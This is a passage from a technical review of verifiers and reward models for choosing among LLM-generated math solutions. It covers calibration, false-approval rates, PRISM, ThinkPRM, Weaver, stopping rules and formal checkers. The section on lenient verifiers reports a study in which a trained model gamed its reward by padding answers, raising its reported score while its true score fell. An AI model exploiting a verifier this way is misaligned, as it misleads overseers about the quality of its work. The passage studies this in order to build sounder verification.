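Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. If a calibration method applies one increasing function to every solution's score, the top-ranked solution stays first, whether its score is 0.95 or 0.05. Park and colleagues themselves say that ranking doesn't require calibration.

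Rescaling the step scores before combining them leaves the order of solutions unchanged if each solution's score is its minimum or last step score, but it can change the order if the score is an average or product. For example, a solution with steps scored 0.9 and 0.5 has a higher average than one with two steps scored 0.69, but a lower average after taking square roots of the step scores. There is no reason to expect such a change to favour the correct solution.

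Quantile regression can reorder solutions because it doesn't apply one function to every score. But a low calibration error doesn't show that the new order is better. The lowest ECE in the table from Park and colleagues is 0.004, for AIME solutions generated by Llama 3.2 1B, which solves AIME problems 0.4% of the time. A PRM that gave every step a score of zero would be useless for choosing a solution, but its ECE would equal the average success rate, which is also about 0.004 if partial solutions succeed about as often as fresh attempts.

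High resolution isn't enough either if it comes from differences between problems. Suppose a PRM scores every solution with its problem's pass@1. The scores are perfectly calibrated and separate easy problems from hard ones, but all solutions to the same problem tie. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) makes the same argument about votes weighted by a model's confidence in its answers, and proposes testing how well confidence separates correct from incorrect responses to the same question. For a PRM, the equivalent is how often a correct solution outscores a wrong one to the same problem, though the earlier best-of-1,000 calculations show that even 89% may not be enough.

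A PRM's calibration can be a poor guide to how well it selects solutions. Park and colleagues describe ReasonEval-7B, another open PRM, as fairly well calibrated before any adjustment. But when it was used to choose among 64 solutions by R1-Qwen-7B, accuracy on MATH500 was 62.8%, compared with 75.6% for a single attempt. On AIME, it selected no correct solutions, while a single attempt succeeded 14.1% of the time. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had a large calibration error on AIME but raised accuracy there from 14.1% to 26.7%.

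### Deciding how many samples to draw

Park and colleagues used their calibrated PRM for a task that does need probabilities, which is deciding how many solutions to sample. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the number needed for a probability $C$ of at least one success is

$$N=\frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)},$$

rounded up. With a target of 99%, a problem with a $p$ of 50% needs 7 samples, one with 10% needs 44 and one with 1% needs 459. Park and colleagues capped the number at 64. They took $p$ from the cautious 10th-percentile output and kept the original PRM for ranking the solutions.

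Without calibration, the method drew an average of only 1.25 solutions per AIME problem. The formula gives a single sample only if $p$ is at least 99%, so the original PRM must have predicted near-certain success on at least three quarters of these problems before any solution was generated, although the best generator's actual success rate was 14%.

With calibration, the method worked well on MATH500. Compared with always drawing 64 samples, it used 23% to 64% as many and lost 0.7 to 2.2 points of accuracy. The AIME results were mixed.

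| Generator | Single attempt | 64 samples | Adaptive number | Share of samples used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7% | 5.0% | 3.3% | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 9.3% | 15.0% | 15.2% | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.9% | 11.7% | 18.9% | 91% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 7.8% | 18.3% | 12.2% | 97% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 14.1% | 26.7% | 18.0% | 96% |

Accuracy rose for three generators and fell for three, but little of this can come from adapting the number of samples. Llama 3.2 1B used all 64 samples on every problem, and its score still changed. For R1-Qwen-7B, adapting saved about as many samples as cutting two of the 60 problems to a single sample would, while accuracy fell by the equivalent of about five problems. Chance, or a difference in how Park and colleagues ran the two methods, probably explains much of the variation.

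Adaptive sampling saves few samples on AIME because any problem with a predicted success rate below about 7% reaches the cap of 64. For problems at the edge of the generator's ability, it is therefore the same as ordinary best-of-64. The formula also guarantees only that a correct solution will be among the samples, not that the PRM will pick it. Park and colleagues state in their proof that they assume a perfect reward model for the final choice.

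### The false positive rate a hard problem requires

Calibration measures don't say how good a verifier has to be on a hard problem, but the formula for precision does. If precision has to be at least some target $\tau$, solving that formula for α gives

$$\alpha\le\frac{p(1-\beta)(1-\tau)}{\tau(1-p)}.$$

If the verifier rejects 10% of correct solutions, α can be at most the following.

| Pass@1 | For 50% precision | For 90% precision | For 99% precision |
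|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.009% |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.01% | 0.0009% |

When pass@1 is low, a problem that is ten times harder requires an α about ten times lower.

Measured verifiers are far from these figures. On the olympiad proofs in Hard2Verify, GPT-5 had the lowest α of the verifiers shown earlier, at 6.3%, and rejected 14.3% of correct solutions. At those rates, it would reach 90% precision only on problems with a pass@1 of about 40% or more. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, pass@1 would have to be at least about 78%.

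A user can lower α, the share of wrong solutions the verifier accepts, by raising the threshold, but this also rejects more correct solutions. At a pass@1 of 1%, reaching 90% precision requires an α of about 0.1% if the verifier keeps every correct solution, and about 0.01% if it keeps only 10% of them. A higher threshold improves precision only if it rejects a larger share of the wrong solutions than of the correct ones. When it does, the user can make up for the lost correct solutions by drawing more samples.

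It also takes a lot of data to show that α is this low. The chance that a verifier approves none of $n$ independent wrong solutions is $(1-\alpha)^n$, which for an α of 0.1% falls below 5% when $n$ reaches about 3,000. A test would therefore need about that many wrong solutions, all rejected, to show with 95% confidence that α is no higher than 0.1%. If the verifier approved one, the test would need about 4,700. Hard2Verify has 158 wrong solutions, and rejecting all of them would show only that α is below about 1.9%, at the same confidence level.

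The 3,000 solutions also have to be independent, which rules out taking 100 solutions from each of 30 problems. A generator repeats the same mistakes, so those solutions might contain only a few dozen distinct errors. A program can easily find wrong solutions to problems with a final answer. Someone has to read proofs, however, and reading 3,000 would take 4,500 hours at the 90 minutes per solution that Hard2Verify's annotators took. Measuring β is even harder, because at a pass@1 of 1%, 3,000 wrong solutions come with only about 30 correct ones.

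### Calibration where it counts

A calibrated score could replace a fixed error rate. If solutions scored 0.9 or higher were correct at least 90% of the time on every kind of problem, a threshold of 0.9 would give at least 90% precision, and nobody would need to know α. The difficulty is keeping the score calibrated across all kinds of problems.

A PRM's scores have to be calibrated separately at each level of difficulty, because they can be accurate on average and still be far too high on hard problems. Suppose a PRM gives 1,000 solutions a score of 0.9, and 900 of them are correct. If 940 of the solutions came from easy problems, with 893 correct, and the other 60 came from hard problems, with 7 correct, a score of 0.9 would mean a 95% chance of being right on an easy problem and a 12% chance on a hard one.

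Calibration also has to hold among the highest scores. Best-of-1,000 returns only the top-scoring solution, so errors in the other 999 scores matter only if they change which solution ranks first. ECE weights every prediction equally, so on hard problems, where most predictions are low, it mainly reflects calibration among low scores. Park and colleagues also report a version that weights every bin equally, regardless of size. For Llama 3.1 8B on AIME, calibration reduced ordinary ECE from 0.28 to 0.08 but reduced the equally weighted version only from 0.46 to 0.40. Since this generator rarely succeeds on AIME, the bins with few predictions are presumably the high-scoring ones. If so, the predictions that best-of-N relies on were still poorly calibrated.

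A measurement also holds only for the generator that wrote the solutions. Because α can rise sharply when the generator gets stronger, a threshold that works for one model may fail for its successor. Park et al. and Qiao et al. both improved calibration by collecting rollouts from the generator in use, but each new generator would need new rollouts.

Even with such data, a user facing a new problem doesn't know its pass@1. A calibrated prediction from the problem alone could estimate it, and the user could then demand stronger evidence on harder problems. The prediction would have to distinguish a 1% chance of success from a 0.1% chance, because the required α differs by a factor of ten. Eight rollouts per step are too few to train a PRM to do that.

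### Returning no answer

Standard best-of-N returns its top-scoring solution even when all the scores are low. On a problem with a pass@1 of 1%, 100 samples contain no correct solution 37% of the time, and best-of-100 then returns a wrong one. Preventing this requires allowing the verifier to reject every candidate.

A verifier that just meets the requirement for this problem, with an α of 0.1% and a β of 10%, approves at least one of 100 samples 63% of the time. A user who picks at random from any approved solutions gets a correct answer 57% of the time, a wrong one 6% of the time and no answer 37% of the time. If the user insisted on an answer every time, nearly all of that 37% would become wrong answers.

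How sure the user should be before accepting an answer depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses $c$ points and abstaining scores zero, accepting an answer improves the expected score only when its probability of being right exceeds $c/(1+c)$. With a loss of 4 points, this threshold is 80%. Applying it requires calibrated probabilities, not just a correct ranking of answers.

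Few PRM methods include the option to abstain. Park and colleagues mention that a system could output "I don't know" when the predicted chance of success is too low, but their own system gives the hardest problems the most samples. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) trains a reward model on choices in which people could reject every response. The model learns how good a response to a given prompt must be to be better than no response, and it scores each response relative to that level.

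Outside mathematics, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) trained a selector to show or withhold answers to trivia questions. The selector showed more answers, and a smaller share of them were wrong. The experiment used one family of models and short factual questions, and checking answers to such questions is very different from checking a long argument.

Benchmarks give developers little reason to add an option to abstain. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examined four benchmarks and found that none gave credit for declining to answer, so a guess never scored worse than an abstention. Best-of-N tests of PRMs have the same flaw when they report only the share of problems answered correctly.

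Bae's test on hard MATH500 problems counts correct and wrong answers separately. With the stricter of the two PRM thresholds, the user got no answer on 72.1% of the problems, and about a third of the answers returned were wrong.

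## Other ways to reduce wrong approvals

Besides calibration, researchers have tried to separate correct solutions from wrong ones by changing how a PRM is trained, having it write out its checks, or combining several verifiers. A stopping rule is meant to limit the damage from the verifier's errors rather than prevent them. Formal proof checkers avoid these errors altogether, but both the problem and the solution must be written in a formal language.

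### Training on pairs of steps

PRISM, the training method that Agrawal and colleagues propose, shows the PRM two possible next steps for the same partial solution, one right and one wrong. If the PRM scores them $r^+$ and $r^-$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(r^+-r^-),\quad\text{where}\quad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the right and wrong steps' scores, so training just widens that gap. If the right step scores 0.85 and the wrong one 0.80, cross-entropy still pushes the wrong step's score hard towards zero, even though the two steps may share most of their reasoning.

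The human labels in PRM800K supply about 26,000 such pairs. To get more without new labelling, Agrawal and colleagues take a later step from the same solution and treat it as a wrong next step. In solving a quadratic equation, for example, the root may be correct, but stating it before the simplifications that lead to it is premature. This raises the total to about 220,000 pairs. They then discard pairs in which the PRM scores the wrong step higher, and train on 132,000 pairs in four rounds, starting with wide score gaps and ending with narrow ones.

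The table shows step error rates on PRMBench for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B before and after several kinds of further training.

| Further training | Wrong steps approved | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Cross-entropy, with premature steps | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Pairwise loss, without premature steps | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% |

The loss and the extra pairs each helped a little, and together they helped much more. PRISM also had a better trade-off between the two error rates across thresholds, so it did more than make the PRM stricter.

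Most of the improvement, however, was on one kind of mistake. The PRM's benchmark score for circular reasoning rose from 55.0 to 66.0, but its score for statements altered just enough to be false rose only from 69.1 to 70.1. Training on premature steps would produce this pattern, because a circular argument also uses a result before establishing it. PRISM also discards pairs in which the PRM scores the wrong step above the right one, which may matter because best-of-N selects exactly this kind of mistake.

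On the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench, the PRM located the first mistake in 58.5% of flawed solutions, up from 54.6%, but accepted 72.6% of correct solutions, down from 85.5%. F1 fell from 66.7 to 64.8 there, but rose slightly on grade-school problems, from 81.8 to 82.4.

Agrawal and colleagues report best-of-N gains of up to 33%, with the largest gains for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which comes from a different model family than the PRM. They tested best-of-N on 100 problems from MATH500 and on programming tasks, using generators of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and choosing answers by a score-weighted vote. They didn't report these results separately for problems the generator rarely solves. On AIME 2024 they tested only guided search, where PRISM also helped. When they used the PRM to train a 1.5-billion-parameter generator, PRISM raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 31.2% to 42.5%, but accuracy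 stayed at zero on AIME and fell from 5.0% to 4.0% on olympiad problems.

With a wrong-approval rate of 47.1%, most approved solutions would still be wrong when correct ones are rare, according to a rough estimate from the earlier formula for independent step errors. Before PRISM, a correct solution was about 1.4 times as likely to pass as one with a single wrong step. After PRISM, it is about 1.85 times as likely (87.3% divided by 47.1%). At a pass@1 of 1%, that raises precision from 1.4% to 1.8% if each wrong solution has one mistake. With five independent mistakes in each, precision would be about 18%. For half of the approved solutions to be correct, a correct solution would have to be 99 times as likely to pass as a wrong one.

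PRISM also approves fewer correct solutions. Under the same assumptions, a correct 20-step solution would pass every step about 7% of the time, down from 39%. In practice, step errors cluster, so the true figure is probably higher, but a user would still need more samples or a lower threshold.

### Writing out the check

ThinkPRM, from Khalifa and colleagues, reasons about each step in writing before giving a verdict. The models it is built on can already reason at length, but they are unreliable verifiers without further training. Some try to solve the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution, and others repeat themselves until they reach the output limit.

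To fix this, Khalifa and colleagues had QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, write checks of PRM800K solutions. They kept 1,000 checks that were short enough and whose verdicts matched the human labels on every step. These contain about 8,000 step labels, roughly 1% of the dataset. After fine-tuning on them, the 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM beat a discriminative PRM built on the same base model and trained on all of PRM800K.

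A model can also use more computation on a written check. It can sample several checks of the same solution and average their scores, or it can extend a single check with a phrase such as "Let's verify again", which prompts it to review its first check. Khalifa and colleagues tried the second method on 200 Omni-MATH solutions from ProcessBench. ThinkPRM improved as its checks grew longer and ended up 15 F1 points above the discriminative PRM, while an untrained judge got worse beyond 16,000 tokens. When they gave both methods the same number of tokens for best-of-N on MATH500, averaging separate checks sometimes did slightly better.

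ThinkPRM's advantage in best-of-N was mostly on the harder problems (levels 3 to 5 of MATH500 and the hardest three of four difficulty groups in a set of 86 graduate-level physics questions). It also selected better than the discriminative PRM among solutions that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct generated for AIME 2024. Still, the 7-billion-parameter version approved 49.1% of the wrong steps in PRMBench, about the same as PRISM, and rejected more of the correct steps than PRISM did.

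Khalifa and colleagues describe three weaknesses of ThinkPRM. First, its scores cluster near 0 and 1, because they come from the probability of a single word that the model has usually already settled on. If many wrong solutions score almost 1, the scores do little to separate the top solutions, and best-of-N accuracy drops towards that of a yes-or-no verifier. Second, a verdict on one step can affect later verdicts, and after rejecting a step, ThinkPRM is more likely to reject the steps that follow. Third, writing a check takes far more compute than producing a number, and the total grows with every candidate.

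### One verdict or many

Written critiques may work better for judging a whole solution than for judging every step. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) compared discriminative and generative versions of both PRMs and outcome reward models. A generative outcome model writes a critique and then gives one verdict on the whole solution.

In mathematics, the results with human step labels from PRM800K broadly agreed with earlier work. Discriminative PRMs beat discriminative outcome models, and generative models of both kinds beat both. The generative outcome model was usually the best of the four at judging final answers, and its lead over the generative PRM was wider on the olympiad problems.

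The ranking changed on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions in 14 domains, including law and health. The generative outcome model was the most reliable, the two discriminative models were about equal, and the generative PRM was not competitive. This held for several generators with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

Lee and colleagues attribute the PRMs' trouble partly to the length of solutions, since errors accumulate when a verifier combines many step scores. If the logarithm of each step score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the error in the logarithm of their product has a standard deviation of 0.2 after four steps and 0.5 after 25. Lee and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that a PRM's expected squared error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. Their bound for outcome models doesn't grow, but only because they assume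 that the variance of those models' errors stays below a fixed limit regardless of length.

The measurements support the theory more for generative PRMs than for discriminative ones. Across domains, the correlation between average solution length and improvement over a majority vote was −0.61 for the generative PRM and −0.06 for the discriminative PRM. The discriminative PRM also scored each solution by its lowest step score, so its errors needn't accumulate as they would if the step scores were multiplied.

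The training data may explain part of the generative PRM's failure. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, not people, labelled the steps on MMLU-Pro. Lee and colleagues then kept only written checks that matched the step labels, as with ThinkPRM. A check of a long solution has more labels to match, so this filter removed many long solutions. As a result, the PRM was trained mostly on short ones. A generative PRM with better labels for long solutions might do much better.

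PRMs also reject solutions that contain a mistake but recover from it. Lee and colleagues tested this on ProcessBench solutions with a wrong step and a right final answer, which make up 15.3% of the set, and PRMs did especially badly. But the test counted approval as the right verdict, and many of these solutions reach their answers through flawed reasoning, so some of the PRMs' apparent errors were correct rejections. These results are a good reason to use a generative outcome model when only the final answer matters, but they don't show that it approves fewer unsound arguments.

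### Combining weak verifiers

Weaver, Saad-Falcon and colleagues' system, combines up to 33 reward models and prompted judges. A plain average works badly because weak verifiers count as much as strong ones. With 100 samples per question from Llama 3.3 70B, choosing the response with the highest average score from ten top-ranked reward models gave 69.1% accuracy over four benchmarks, barely above the 68.4% from a single attempt. Weaver scored 87.7%, compared with 72.2% for a majority vote and a coverage of 91.9%.

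Weaver turns each verifier's scores into yes-or-no votes, drops verifiers that appear too unreliable, and gives the rest different weights. Let $a_i$ be the share of correct solutions that verifier $i$ approves, and $\alpha_i$ the share of wrong ones. If every verifier approves a solution, the odds that it is correct are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{a_1}{\alpha_1}\times\frac{a_2}{\alpha_2}\times\dots$$

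A rejection by verifier $i$ contributes $(1-a_i)/(1-\alpha_i)$ instead. The calculation assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent once we know whether the solution is correct.

The same assumption lets Weaver estimate $a_i$ and $\alpha_i$ with very few labels. If a share $\pi$ of all solutions is correct, two verifiers $i$ and $j$ should both approve a share

$$\pi a_i a_j+(1-\pi)\alpha_i\alpha_j.$$

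Weaver measures how often each verifier approves a solution and how often each pair of verifiers approves the same one. Three verifiers give six equations for six unknown rates, and adding more gives more equations than unknowns. Weaver then finds the rates that best fit the equations. It estimates $\pi$ from a labelled sample of about 1% of the questions, which is only five to ten.

Suppose five verifiers each approve 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, each approval multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by 4.5, so approval by all five multiplies them by about 1,800. At a pass@1 of 1%, about 95% of the solutions approved by all five would be correct.

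Now suppose that 5% of wrong solutions contain a mistake that all five verifiers miss. Each verifier can still have an α of 20%, but unanimous approval now has an α of about 5%, and only about 11% of the unanimously approved solutions are correct. Adding more verifiers that miss the same mistake can't raise that share above 17%, however well they do on other solutions. Weaver's estimates would also be wrong, because Weaver would treat agreement on the shared mistake as evidence that the verifiers are accurate.

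In practice, verifiers seem to share some mistakes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that adding verifiers improved accuracy by up to 8.5% over the best single one, but with diminishing returns, which they attribute partly to "correlated biases on hard examples". Using models from different companies may not solve this. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues (2025), which found that models' errors are substantially correlated, even across architectures and providers.

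Combining verifiers with learned weights can also make selection worse. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a learned combination of nine verifier outputs scored 52.3%, while the best single verifier scored 59.3%. The weak verifiers diluted the strong one's signal, and the training set was too small to learn reliable weights.

### Stopping before wrong solutions take over

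Yano and colleagues leave the verifier unchanged and limit the number of samples. Their rule, which needs no labels, applies the theory that best-of-N can get worse when scores vary more among wrong solutions than among correct ones.

1. Draw at least 32 solutions and score them.
2. Fit two overlapping normal distributions to the scores.
3. Treat the group with the higher mean as correct and the other as wrong.
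4. If the lower group is more spread out, use the formula for $n^*$ to estimate where its best score catches up with that of the higher group.
5. Stop if the number of samples has reached $n^*$. Otherwise draw more and repeat.

With the outcome reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and a budget of 8,192 samples, the rule saved 28% of the computation and barely changed average accuracy, which went from 39.5% to 39.4%. On the problems where extra samples lowered accuracy, the rule raised it from 4.9% to 8.6%. Stopping at 32 samples would have given 15.7% on those problems, so the rule recovered only about a third of the lost accuracy.

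The two-group fit is likely to fail when correct solutions are very rare. At a pass@1 of 1%, 32 samples contain no correct solution 72% of the time. Both fitted groups then consist of wrong solutions, perhaps convincing mistakes and obvious ones, and the rule treats the convincing mistakes as correct. If the convincing group has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, and the obvious group has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2.5, $n^*$ is about 7, and the rule stops at 32 samples, probably before the generator has written a correct solution.

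Wrong solutions can produce the pattern that allows the rule to stop even if they all contain the same kind of mistake. Several reward models gave wrong solutions a long tail of low scores, which two normal distributions can fit with a narrow high group and a wide low one. More samples may not correct the fit, since 300 would contain only about three correct solutions, too few to form a visible group.

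Yano and colleagues checked how often the groups were assigned the wrong way round. Stopping does harm when wrong solutions have the higher mean score and the smaller spread, which happened in only 1.4% of problem-generator pairs. Requiring the means to differ by at least one point reduced this to 0.4%. But they used the true labels to define the groups, so the check can't show how often the fit finds two groups of wrong solutions. They acknowledge that score distributions without two clear peaks need further work.

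### Lenient verifiers in training

Wrong approvals can do more damage when a verifier helps train the generator, because the generator can learn to produce whatever the verifier wrongly approves. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured this on a task where a program can compute the true reward exactly.

In this task, a policy allows or blocks a request, such as one for access to a cloud service, based on ten features of the request. A language model has to name the features that determined the decision. Only 124,416 combinations are possible, so a program can find every smallest set of features that is enough to determine each decision. Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with different verifiers and tracked its true score, which started at 0.731. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two training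 runs.

| Verifier used in training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Lenient: checks that the named features are enough | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Lenient: rewards relevant features, ignores extra ones | 0.692 |
| Noisy: misreads 5% of features | 0.821 |
| Noisy: misreads 15% of features | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noisy: misreads 30% of features | 0.641 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.714 |

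Neither lenient verifier penalises unnecessary features, so the model learned to pad its answers with them. With the verifier that checks only that an answer has enough features, the reported score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The noisy verifiers were too strict on average. The model learned no comparable way to exploit them, but they weakened the training signal, and heavy noise left the true score as low as leniency did.

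Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two answers. At the same rate of these errors, and allowing for steps that taught the model nothing, lenient verifiers did about 2.3 times as much damage as strict ones. The researchers recommend erring towards strictness. Leniency also lowered the true score in all ten repeat runs with other software and settings, but by only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally.

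These results come from models with about 4 billion parameters on one family of tasks. Arunkumar and colleagues also tried training on 14 real policies, but the task was too easy for them to measure any damage. They cite a study of GSM8K by Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026) in which random false negatives did more harm than random false positives. One possible explanation is that a model can learn to exploit a verifier that always overlooks the same fault, but can't learn to exploit random approvals.

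### Formal proof checkers

A formal proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. Apart from faults in the checker, α is zero for the theorem as stated, so precision is 100% at any pass@1 above zero and every extra sample can help. Saad-Falcon and colleagues give the example of MiniF2F, a benchmark of formally stated competition problems, where Llama 3.1 8B can match the much larger Llama 3.1 70B if a perfect verifier such as Lean chooses among repeated samples.

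A checker can't detect whether the formal statement matches the original problem. In the earlier problem about the largest possible value of $|a|+|b|+|c|$, the full statement has two parts: that 17 is possible, and that nothing larger is. A checker given both parts would reject the generator's solution, which never proved the second. If someone formalised only the first part, the checker would accept a proof that omits the harder second part. In the coloured-ball problem, a formal statement that made Bob return the same ball he received would allow a valid proof that the answer is 1/6.

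Arunkumar and colleagues measured a similar error in their policies. Their program follows any given policy exactly, but when they deleted the most important rule from its copy of one policy, it gave the wrong decision for 10.1% of all possible requests. Comparing that copy with the complete policy was the only way to detect the mistake.

When correct solutions are rare, a few mistranslated problem statements can account for a large share of the accepted proofs. Suppose a generator attempts 100 very hard problems, and translation errors have made five of them easy. If it proves those five and only five of the other 95, half of the accepted proofs are for the wrong theorem. Sampling more proofs of a misstated theorem doesn't help, but someone can check each problem's statement just once, and the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

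The generator must also be able to write its solution in the formal language. Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that Lean can't process every mathematical proof, and many questions outside mathematics have no suitable formal statement. A checker could confirm the calculations in a GPQA science question, but not the physical or chemical assumptions behind them. Before a checker could be used on the violin mute question, someone would have to state how added mass changes the bridge's resonance, which is most of what the question asks.
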